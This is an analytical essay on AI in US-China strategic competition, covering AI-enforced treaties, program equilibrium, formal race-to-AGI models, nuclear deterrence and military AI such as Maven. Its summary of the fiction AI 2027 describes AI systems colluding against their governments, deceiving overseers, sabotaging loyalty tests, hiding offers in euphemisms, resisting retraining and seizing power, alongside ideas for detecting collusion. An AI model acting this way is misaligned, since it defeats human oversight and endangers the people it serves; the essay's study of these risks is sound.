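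An air-defence system that shoots down a missile can also calculate where it came from and fire back within seconds. If the launcher is in a nuclear power's territory, firing back is an attack on that country. Armed forces could let machines destroy incoming missiles but require a person to approve any strike on the launchers. Waiting for approval would make them slower to stop the next salvo, a delay that a large country could probably withstand but a small one might not.

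## The case for letting AI systems negotiate and enforce agreements

Machines that command two countries' weapons could, in principle, settle a dispute between them instead of fighting. The best-known version of this idea is a warning, D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, which Joseph Sargent filmed in 1970. In it, a computer that controls America's nuclear missiles discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers fire missiles to get it back. The joined machines end up ruling both superpowers, which therefore can no longer go to war with each other.

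Some researchers think AI could solve the commitment problem, which can stop two governments from making an agreement they both want because either might later break it. If an AI system controlled the means of breaking the agreement, and would uphold it even if its own government changed its mind, the other government would have less reason to fear a violation.

### The treaty in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a work of fiction that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It has two endings, and in both the American and Chinese governments first fail to reach a deal on their own. In one, China offers large concessions for a pause, and the American president refuses because America is winning. In the other, officials consider a pause, a joint project and an inspection body, but neither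 side trusts the technical checks or wants to be seen giving in.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain's system, Agent-5, secretly pursues its own goals. The Chinese system recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same, and the two agree to support each other against their human masters. Each warns its country's generals about the weapons the other country is building, and both militaries respond by giving the systems more control. In 2029 the systems propose a treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Its stated purpose is to help both countries flourish, but it serves the two systems' goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

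The "slowdown" ending is better for Americans. OpenBrain catches its disloyal system in time and builds a loyal one, Safer-4. China's system, DeepCent-2, is still disloyal, and in July 2028 it secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The two systems write a decoy treaty that gives both governments nearly everything they want, and design Consensus-1 to enforce both the treaty and their real bargain. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. The treaty prevents a war, but two years later the Chinese government falls in a coup that the AI systems planned.

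In both of the story's endings, the two countries replace their chips. Inspectors can confirm the replacement but not what the new system will do with its power, which a government would need to check. The story is not evidence of how likely any of this is.

### Adviser, monitor, binding device or successor

*AI 2027* combines several jobs that governments could give to AI separately. The jobs differ greatly in how much control a state gives up.

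| Role | What it requires | What the state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser to human negotiators | A loyal system whose advice officials can check | Nothing formally, but a good deal if officials always follow the advice |
| Neutral monitor | Software and sensors that neither side can tamper with | The ability to hide a violation |
| Device that binds a state to a promise | Forces that obey the treaty even when their own government orders otherwise | The freedom to break that promise |
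| Joint successor | Confidence that the new system will serve both countries, and the replacement of most older systems | Nearly everything, perhaps permanently |

An AI adviser might notice that Washington cares most about limiting the largest training runs while Beijing cares most about buying chips, and suggest a trade. A government can use such an adviser without its rival's consent and can reject bad advice. The risk is that officials stop rejecting it. *AI 2027* depicts a June 2028 summit where American diplomats wear earpieces, their Chinese counterparts consult laptops, and the AIs steer the talks.

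Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control. A machine might be more acceptable than human inspectors because it could read a rival's secret records, report only whether the rival had kept to the agreed limit, and then be erased. Both sides would have to be sure that it was sending nothing else. A monitor cannot stop a violation, so governments would still have to decide how to respond to its reports.

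AI systems could enforce an agreement by preventing violations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that two countries could verifiably restrict their automated armed forces to obey a treaty, or have third-party "treaty bots" enforce it. If the treaty protected data centres, for example, a restricted drone fleet would refuse an order to bomb one. But this would do little to protect the data centres if the same government kept a hundred bombers with human crews. The restrictions bind a state only to the extent that it has handed its power to machines, so a government that wants others to believe its promises has to delegate more.

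A joint successor like Consensus-1 requires governments to give up the most control. They decide once what the system should do and then give it the power to act on that decision, whereas in a shared project run by people they keep their votes and can keep arguing about what the system should do.

### Two programs that read each other

Game theory has a precise model of a binding device, which Tennenholtz (2004) formalised in *Program Equilibrium*. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in a paper also called *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to work by Howard in 1988. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. A shared computer runs both programs, and each program can read the other's text before choosing a move.

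Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to mine, hold back. Otherwise, race." With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, this program does as follows against two simpler ones, with A's payoff listed first.

| | B: hold back only if identical | B: always race | B: always hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hold back only if identical | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
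| A: always race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A: always hold back | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If both submit the conditional program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If A switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and B races, so A gets at most 2. Neither player can gain by switching, even though they play only once and no court enforces the result. Racing was the better choice in the original game because A's move could not affect B's, but here A cannot prepare to race without B's program detecting it.

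The test for an exact copy is fragile, since one extra space in the code would set off a race. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) looks for programs that cooperate more reliably.

A more serious limitation for diplomacy is that programs can enforce unfair bargains. Tennenholtz proves that they can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff, which is 2 in this game. Suppose the agreed program makes B always hold back but lets A race with a probability of one third. If either player submits a different program, the other races. A then gets about 3.3 on average if both submit the agreed program, and B gets 2. B gains nothing over an open race, but it cannot do better by submitting a different program. The two governments would therefore still have to bargain over which program to use.

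### What the two governments lack

In Tennenholtz's model, the players share a computer that shows each program to the other and runs exactly what they submitted. The United States and China have no such computer, so either could show its rival one program and run another. It is hard to verify which program a chip is running.

Even an honest copy of the program might not reveal much. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that early work on AI safety often imagined elegant systems that similarly intelligent ones could read easily. No one can tell by inspecting the weights of today's models whether they would keep a treaty in a crisis. The two governments could avoid interpreting each other's models by both running the same one, but at least one would have to share a model it might prefer to keep secret. Identical copies could also act differently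 if they received different information, for instance if one government told its copy that the other had attacked.

The program also has to stay in place. Tennenholtz's game ends once the players submit their programs, but a treaty may have to last for decades. A government could prove that its forces were running the agreed software and replace it the next day.

*AI 2027* offers an answer to this problem. Each country gradually replaces its chips with tamper-evident ones that can run only the treaty's AI. If a country breaks the agreement when 30 per cent of its chips have been replaced, it has to fight those chips as well as all of its rival's. As a rough illustration, if fighting strength depended only on computing power and each country had 100 units, the country that broke the agreement would have 70 units against 130.

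The safeguard is weaker when the two countries are unequal. In the scenario's slowdown ending, OpenBrain has about five times as much computing power as DeepCent. If America had 500 units and China 100, America could break the treaty at the 30 per cent mark with 350 units against 250. It would be outmatched only once it had replaced more than 40 per cent of its chips. Even with a larger lead, it would be outmatched once it had replaced half. This suggests that the stronger country should replace its chips first, but in *AI 2027* the two countries replace theirs at the same pace.

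All of this assumes that the new chips would enforce the treaty. If Consensus-1 has other goals, it gains more power to pursue them with each chip that a country replaces.

### Promises and threats

Rendall and colleagues think AGI might let countries make binding commitments, which could help both cooperation and coercion. They cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Jim Baker's 2026 chapter *Machines and Order*, and MacAskill and Moorhouse. Baker's chapter appears in *Geopolitics of AI*, whose editor, Hal Brands, is less interested in shared guarantees. According to a review by Alnajar, Brands thinks stability in the age of AGI depends on American advantage.

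The case for cooperation is strongest when it could avert the kind of preventive war Fearon described. In the earlier example, a permanent even split was worth 5 to the declining state and an immediate war was worth 4, but the rising state could not commit to keeping the split. Suppose a machine now enforces the split, but each year, starting next year, it has a probability *h* of failing, in which case the rival takes everything. The split is then worth 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9*h*) to the declining state, which is more than 4 if *h* is below about 3 per cent. If war were worth only 2 to the state, it could accept a failure rate of nearly 17 per cent. A binding device could therefore prevent a war without being perfectly reliable, especially a war between nuclear powers.

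AI systems that enforce agreements could also make threats believable. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an irrevocable commitment to retaliate against weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would also hurt the country that made the commitment. This might deter an attack if the enemy could inspect the system's code, which it could not do with the Soviet Union's secret Perimeter system.

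A state could use such a system for blackmail as easily as for defence. Suppose two countries dispute offshore gas fields, and one programs its forces to attack unless it gets 60 per cent of the gas. If the other learns of this in time, accepting 40 per cent may be its best choice. Each country therefore has a reason to commit first. If both commit to demanding 60 per cent at the same moment, their forces will go to war, and neither government will be able to call them off. Human leaders bluff and back down in crises, which makes their promises less reliable but also lets them avoid carrying out their threats.

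### Trusting two systems at once

In an ordinary negotiation, a government distrusts its rival but relies on its own diplomats. If AI systems do the bargaining, it also has to trust its own system. In *AI 2027*, the White House can rely on its AI negotiator and Beijing cannot, although both governments see much the same evidence.

American diplomats in the story warn Beijing that DeepCent-2 is disloyal, and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. Beijing suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then supply tests for the Chinese to run themselves, and DeepCent-2 passes. The diplomats point out that it may have sabotaged the tests, since it has been running security at China's data centres. Their warning is true, but an American government that wanted to cripple a loyal Chinese system would say the same thing. A state may therefore have little reason to believe a rival's warning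 about its AI, even when the rival has the best evidence.

Suppose each country's system has a 90 per cent chance of being loyal. If these chances are independent, there is an 81 per cent chance that both systems are loyal and a 1 per cent chance that neither is. They may not be independent, because American and Chinese developers use similar methods and Chinese labs train their models partly on the outputs of American ones. If the two systems always failed together, the chance that neither was loyal would be 10 per cent. Two disloyal systems might collude against both governments.

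Collusion between AI systems would be hard to recognise because it could look like successful diplomacy. When experts from two hostile countries independently recommend the same treaty, their governments have good reason to think it is fair. If those experts are AI systems that share a goal neither government has, their agreement may show only that the treaty serves that goal.

Economists have studied a similar problem among firms. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes legal contracts as conditional commitments, in which each party's promise depends on the other's. It gives the example of sellers that promise to match their competitors' prices. No seller can then win customers by undercutting the others, so prices can settle at the level a monopolist would charge, at the customers' expense. Two AI systems that could read each other's code might likewise be able to make reliable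 deals at their governments' expense. This happens in *AI 2027*, where Consensus-1 enforces both the public treaty and a secret one between the AI systems.

There is little evidence on whether rival systems would collude. The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can coordinate without their developer noticing, but those agents all ran on one company's models, so it does not show that American and Chinese systems would coordinate with each other.

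Governments could make collusion harder. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, researchers cut off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. They then question isolated copies about Agent-4's earlier research and catch them in contradictory lies. Officials could question separate copies of a negotiator in the same way, and have an unrelated model review each proposal. Cutting off communication between the two countries' negotiators would be more difficult, because they have to exchange messages to do their job. DeepCent-2 might even use euphemisms to make its secret offer in messages that anyone can read.

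A larger number of competing systems might help, since any one of them could expose the others. In AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three American companies are close together in the lead. More systems could also mean more parties to a secret deal. A bargain that balances the interests of several AI systems may still leave people with only the remainder. A reader commenting on the scenario's LessWrong version describes its Consensus-1 as limiting one AI to 25 per cent of the resources in space and another to 50 per cent, with the rest distributed through arrangements that involve people.

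### Agreements that no one can end

Treaties usually let governments withdraw. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. Consensus-1, by contrast, puts its treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an AI-enforced agreement could last indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret it.

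States that let an AI system enforce a treaty might regret it. Suppose two countries agree to ban a kind of cyberweapon, and twenty years later both need it to stop an attack by a third. The system would prevent them from using it. A vague instruction could be worse. The United States and China could agree that Consensus-1 should help both countries flourish but disagree about what that means for Taiwan. Human diplomats often leave such disagreements unresolved, whereas a system that commanded both armed forces might act on one interpretation. A hacker could do even more harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a cyberattack on an automated military can give the attacker control of it. If one system commanded two militaries, the attacker could gain control of both.

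If the two governments could change the agreement together, they would not be stuck with one they both regretted. If only one wanted to leave, it would still be bound, which is the purpose of a binding device. Any exit that one government can use alone makes its promise less believable, so the governments would have to decide how much of the commitment to sacrifice for a way out.

The two governments could use a machine to enforce only the notice period for withdrawal. Locks on the largest data centres might block prohibited training until six months after either government announced that it was leaving. This would prevent a surprise withdrawal without binding either government forever. The locks would also need much less intelligence than Consensus-1, so they would be easier to check. But a government that expected to dominate its rival within a few years of leaving could still give notice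 and wait, and its rival would have six months to decide whether to attack first.

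## Is restraint in a state's own interest?

A government that agrees to limit its AI will probably keep to the limits only while it expects restraint to serve it better than racing. In the simple games described earlier, whether restraint was better depended on payoffs that the modeler chose. Other models calculate the payoffs from quantities such as the chance of an accident and the value of winning. These models cannot determine whether a government should race, but they show which beliefs would justify racing or restraint.

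### How competition erodes safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

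A large µ means teams can differ widely in skill, so taking more risk rarely changes who wins. If µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking slightly more risk.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

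Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases lowering safety only adds a risk ε of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or choose complete safety if this value is 1 or more. Two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) with µ at 1 settle on a safety level of a half, which gives an even chance of disaster.

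The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when teams know more:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity usually make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does more information. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it is 0.1 ahead of a bitter enemy, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

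There are exceptions. When enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1 per cent for five.

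Published test scores give the United States and China a fair idea of who is ahead and by how much. This is close to the most informed case, in which a narrow gap is especially dangerous. But neither country knows how hard superintelligence will be to build, and Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this ignorance left teams effectively unaware of their own capability. They also acknowledged that secrecy can make trust harder to build. An agreement might avoid some of this conflict between secrecy and trust if inspectors reported whether a rival was keeping its promises but not how advanced its models were.

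Some evidence suggests that companies cut corners under pressure. Miles Brundage, in Perry World House's 2025 collection, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if others did. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days or weeks. Brundage accepts that more mature safety procedures explain part of the change. His examples mostly concern commercial rivals, and governments might be more careful than companies or less careful.

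### When a pause is the better choice

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that teams can be careful but cannot stop, and that they never regard a disaster as worse than a hated rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, changes both assumptions in a model of two states.

Each state either races or pauses to make its AI safe. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its AI causes a catastrophe. If a state that paused wins, there is none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. They note that the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5 per cent, and chose a higher figure to include other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control. It is a judgement and not a measurement. The outcome also depends on four other quantities:

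- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything
- the cost of a catastrophe, *C*, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, which makes it less certain that the state with the lead will win

These quantities determine which of four "worlds" the states end up in. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races. In Safe Harmony, a catastrophe would be so damaging that both pause. In Subversion, the outcome mentioned earlier, the laggard sprints while the frontrunner pauses.

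A simplified example shows where the boundaries come from. It uses the same 15 per cent, but its other numbers are only illustrative and do not come from the paper. Two equally advanced states value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −*C*. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 90 per cent of the time. State A can then expect:

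| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135*C* |
| A races | 0.765 − 0.135*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If A races alone, it has a 76.5 per cent chance of winning safely (0.9 × 0.85) and a 13.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe (0.9 × 0.15). If A pauses alone, it has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and it suffers any catastrophe that B causes.

When *C* is below about 2, A does better by racing, whatever B does, so the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 2 and 21.7, A does best by copying B, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. Above 21.7, A should pause even if B races. This threshold is so high because pausing alone lowers the chance of a catastrophe only from 15 to 13.5 per cent and gives B a much better chance of winning.

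A needs less trust in B when a catastrophe would do more harm. If *C* is 3, A should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 67 per cent chance that B will too. If *C* is 10, a 14 per cent chance is enough.

The thresholds also fall if losing is less terrible. Suppose a safe loss is worth 1 − *W* instead of nothing:

| Winner's advantage | Racing is always better | Each state should copy the other | Pausing is always better |
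|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1 | *C* below 2.0 | 2.0 to 21.7 | above 21.7 |
| *W* = 0.5 | *C* below 0.5 | 0.5 to 10.3 | above 10.3 |
| *W* = 0.25 | never | 0 to 4.7 | above 4.7 |

The advantage from cutting corners matters just as much. If a state racing alone won only 60 per cent of the time instead of 90, and *C* was above about 0.4, a state would do better by pausing whatever its rival did, even with *W* at 1. A government that wants restraint could therefore warn of catastrophe and also look for ways to make racing less effective.

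### How a lead changes the incentives

The formulas in the appendix to Roussel and colleagues' paper also apply to unequal states. When *W* is 1 and technological uncertainty is low, two equal states are in the Trust world if *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed matters less when the winner depends more on luck.

Now suppose the frontrunner would win nine times out of ten if both states raced or both paused. Once *C* is above about 1, the frontrunner is better off pausing even if the laggard races. The laggard has less to lose by racing, since it would probably not win even if both paused. Racing while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 10 to about 33 per cent, and it is better off pausing too only if *C* is above about 3.7. When *C* is between about 1 and 3.7, the states are in the Subversion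 world.

In the model, a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause but the laggard less willing, which explains the earlier doubt that chip controls would stop China from racing during an American pause. However, the model assumes both states gain equally from cutting corners. A country short of chips might not be able to speed up much by doing so, in which case the controls would make racing less attractive to China.

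### What each side gets from a joint pause

If both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, but does so safely. Each has the same chance of winning as in an open race, so neither loses anything by pausing. A halt lasting decades would be different, because neither state would get the prize for a long time, if ever.

*The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models this kind of halt. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get a payoff of 0. A side that builds alone either wins or causes a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe reaches 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. At Roussel and colleagues' figure of 15 per cent, a catastrophe would have to be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good for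 building alone to stop being worthwhile.

In the essay's model, how bad losing would be doesn't affect this threshold, because neither side loses while both hold back. It does affect how much each side has to trust the other. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a worse loss raises the threshold, because one of the two pausing states will eventually lose. This suggests that governments would find it easier to maintain a pause if they expected it to end in a shared project than if they expected the race to resume.

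### What the models leave out

No one has measured *C* or *W*. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful. They cite a 2023 open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that asked for a six-month pause; a poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about extinction; and a declaration by 28 countries at Britain's AI safety summit. This is evidence that people are worried, but it doesn't measure how much national power a government would give up for safety. Governments have not moved steadily towards caution either. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration's job cuts in early 2025 removed most federal employees who worked on AI, including on its safety.

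Some leaders might fear defeat much more than catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials who thought this way would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the simplified example, a leader who believed the slogan would set *C* at or below zero and would always race.

The two governments may also disagree about *C*. Suppose that in the example A sets it at 5 and B at 1. B will race whatever A does. A would prefer a joint pause, but since B is certain to race, A does better by racing too. If A set *C* at 30 instead, it would pause and let B go ahead. In both cases B races because it sets *C* low, and it need not be hostile to A.

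In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) stress common knowledge, meaning that each government must fear AI and also know that the other fears it. They model two countries choosing between normal and accelerated development, and assume that one of them is certain to build AGI. Countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but an agreement between them becomes more stable.

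Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices. In practice, a company's shareholders and executives could gain enormously by winning, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The company would therefore act as though *C* were much lower than it is for the country. Governments could correct this with strict rules, but companies lobby against them.

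Political leaders also have their own interests. Roussel and colleagues mention America's four-year presidential terms, which reward policies that pay off before the next election. A pause would hurt investors at once, and a later president might get the credit for any disaster it prevented. A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggests that, for an ageing leader, rapid progress towards superintelligence might mean the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely.

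The two-state models also leave out third countries, which could catch up during a pause. Most of these models also end as soon as one state wins, although the loser might still build its own unsafe system later. That possibility makes a joint pause more attractive, because winning would not protect a state from its rival's mistakes.

Finally, the states in the simplified example choose once and cannot react. Real governments could resume work if they caught a rival cheating. The sooner they did, the less the rival would gain, so a lone racer's chance of winning might be much closer to 60 per cent than to 90.

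### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

The winner's advantage could approach 1 only if superintelligence gave a state power over nuclear-armed rivals. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, say that whether nuclear deterrence survives will shape the risks and stakes of the AI competition. If it does, even a state far ahead in AI will have to avoid threatening what its nuclear-armed rivals care about most.

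Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of victory. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat or intimidate others in many situations but would still have to fear a nuclear attack, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would not. They compare sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* discusses how such a monopoly might come about through a "wonder weapon" that could get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

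Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The Lawfare article does not endorse the prediction, but says the consequences would be dire if it were right. The winner would soon be the only nuclear power, and could demand tribute from other countries or annex them.

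Fearon thinks faster economic growth from AI is very unlikely to let one country overcome another's nuclear deterrent. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the Perry World House collection, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a country can use them to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If America's existing advantages cannot overcome that deterrent, Fearon sees no reason why AI-driven growth would.

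He compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about what is at stake. To escape the auction, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

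A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Suppose a country has 200 weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average two would survive, and the attacker would have only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. This assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. A single flaw in the defender's software might disable every launcher, but a single mistake in the attacker's software could also ruin the whole operation. Fearon adds that no one could rehearse such an attack realistically, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate whether it would work.

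He thinks cyberattacks on command systems would do only temporary damage, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could also isolate the systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

A nearly perfect missile defence would be even harder to build. An attacker can use decoys, or missiles that change course at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. It can also avoid missiles altogether. Fearon suggests that a country facing much better defences might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or place weapons on the seabed. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo appears to be partly a response to American missile defences.

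### Objections to Fearon's argument

Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define an intelligence beyond human understanding. He argues that if people may credit AI with any power they like, they can imagine endless threats and no defence against them. Rendall and colleagues reply that something hard to conceive of may still be likely. Before modern medicine, viruses were hard to conceive of, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They suggest that people who wonder whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

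The comparison is a good reason to be uncertain whether deterrence would survive, but it does not show that racing would succeed, because a government that cannot predict what superintelligence could do to its enemies also cannot predict whether it could control the technology.

Fearon accepts that countermeasures would be of little use in one case, if AI could control the minds of leaders or officers, though he considers this fanciful. AI that could not do this might still use blackmail or bribery to get the codes it needed, but an attacker would have to succeed with a great many people without any of them raising the alarm.

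A more practical objection is that defences such as submarines and mobile launchers take years to build, and smuggling weapons into another country would be a desperate measure. If a rival went from modest AI to superintelligence in a few months, the defender might not be ready. But the attacker would also need time to make its sensors and drones. The defender's task would be easier, because it would need only a few of its weapons to survive, while the attacker would have to find almost all of them.

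Even a partial advantage could be dangerous. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike look more promising. He thinks a planned attack would remain unlikely, but that in a crisis, fear could make both sides more willing to strike first. To restore their deterrents, countries might build more weapons or program missiles in advance to prevent interference in flight, which would also make the missiles harder to call back.

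Nuclear weapons also do little to protect interests a country would not risk nuclear war for. If China had better AI, it might disable American missiles and bases in the western Pacific and seize Taiwan, if it believed Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. That would be a major defeat for the United States, but it would not put the country itself at China's mercy. Fearon expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in such wars, because attackers have to move across ground that sensors can watch. He says he does not know whether one side could find every intrusion in its own networks while shutting down its opponent's.

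If Fearon is right, *W* is well below 1 in a contest between nuclear powers, and racing is harder to justify. His argument gives much less reason to lower *C*, because a nuclear deterrent works by threatening people and places a government cares about, and a misaligned AI might not care about any of them. Fearon says he has no considered view on the danger from AI that pursues its own goals. He worries more that AI will help small groups make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, which would threaten the United States and China alike.

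### How quickly a lead could disappear

A decisive advantage would also have to last long enough for the winner to use it. Brundage thinks other states will not be far behind the United States, because American companies cannot yet stop sophisticated spies from stealing their models. He cites a 2024 RAND study that found the companies were years away from being able to stop them. Those other states would mainly lack computing power to adapt and run the stolen models, which could limit them seriously. If two countries had the same model but one had 16 times as much computing power, roughly the current American advantage, that country could run 16 times as many copies.

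Karl Mueller, in the same collection, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower". It would let the United States reach AGI first, much as Chinese labs already follow American ones, and try to use the technology more effectively. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system a private company had built. Following would be a poor strategy if AI began to improve itself so quickly that each month of delay left China further behind. It would work better if most of the difficulty lay in using AI.

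Mueller expects countries to need more than a few years to integrate AGI into their economies and armed forces. Factories would take time to build, and Fearon also points to the thousands of decisions that military officials would have to make about training, supply and command. These officials would often disagree because their interests differ, and greater intelligence would not remove those differences. AI could speed up much of this work, and a government afraid of losing could override objections. But a rival would be able to see many of the factories and military exercises and would have time to respond.

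### Evidence that could change minds

People who share Fearon's view should take the prospect of a decisive advantage more seriously if navies learn to track one another's submarines continuously, or if AI systems can reliably tell mobile launchers from decoys in exercises where the defenders are free to cheat. Successful missile defence tests would be weaker evidence, because an attacker could smuggle weapons in or deliver them by torpedo instead.

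People who expect a decisive advantage should become less confident if submarines stay hidden while AI and sensors improve, if rivals keep catching up within months after AI has taken over most AI research, or if new weapons still take years to go from design to use. Evidence about how long leads last will probably come first, since anyone can test published models. Military evidence will be much harder to get, because a government that could find its rival's submarines would keep that ability secret. The absence of public evidence that submarines can be found is therefore only mildly reassuring.

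Evidence that better methods had made the race safer would also give the two governments less reason to stop it. Suppose these methods cut the chance that a racing winner causes a catastrophe from 15 to 1.5 per cent. In the simplified example with *W* at 1, racing would then be the better choice, whatever the rival did, as long as *C* was below about 29, instead of 2.

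## How far armed forces already rely on AI, and how models behave in simulated crises

Several states have already used AI in war, even as governments still argue about whether to race for superintelligence. The best-documented cases are American strikes on Iran, Israeli strikes in Gaza and drone warfare in Ukraine. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials or companies that sell the software. No AI model has had to handle a real crisis between nuclear powers, so researchers use simulations to study how models might behave in one.

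### Maven in the Iran war

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video for objects they might otherwise miss. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the system proposes strikes on possible threats, compares the forces that could carry them out, and gives commanders options. Anthropic's model Claude lets users ask the system questions in ordinary language.

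The United States relied heavily on Maven when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Two unnamed people familiar with the planning told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance (News, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran*, 2026). Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

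These figures are counts of targets, not of decisions by machines. Planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets well in advance. The public record does not show how many strikes began with a suggestion from Maven, how many suggestions officers rejected, or how long they spent on each. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but this does not mean that officers approved strikes in seconds.

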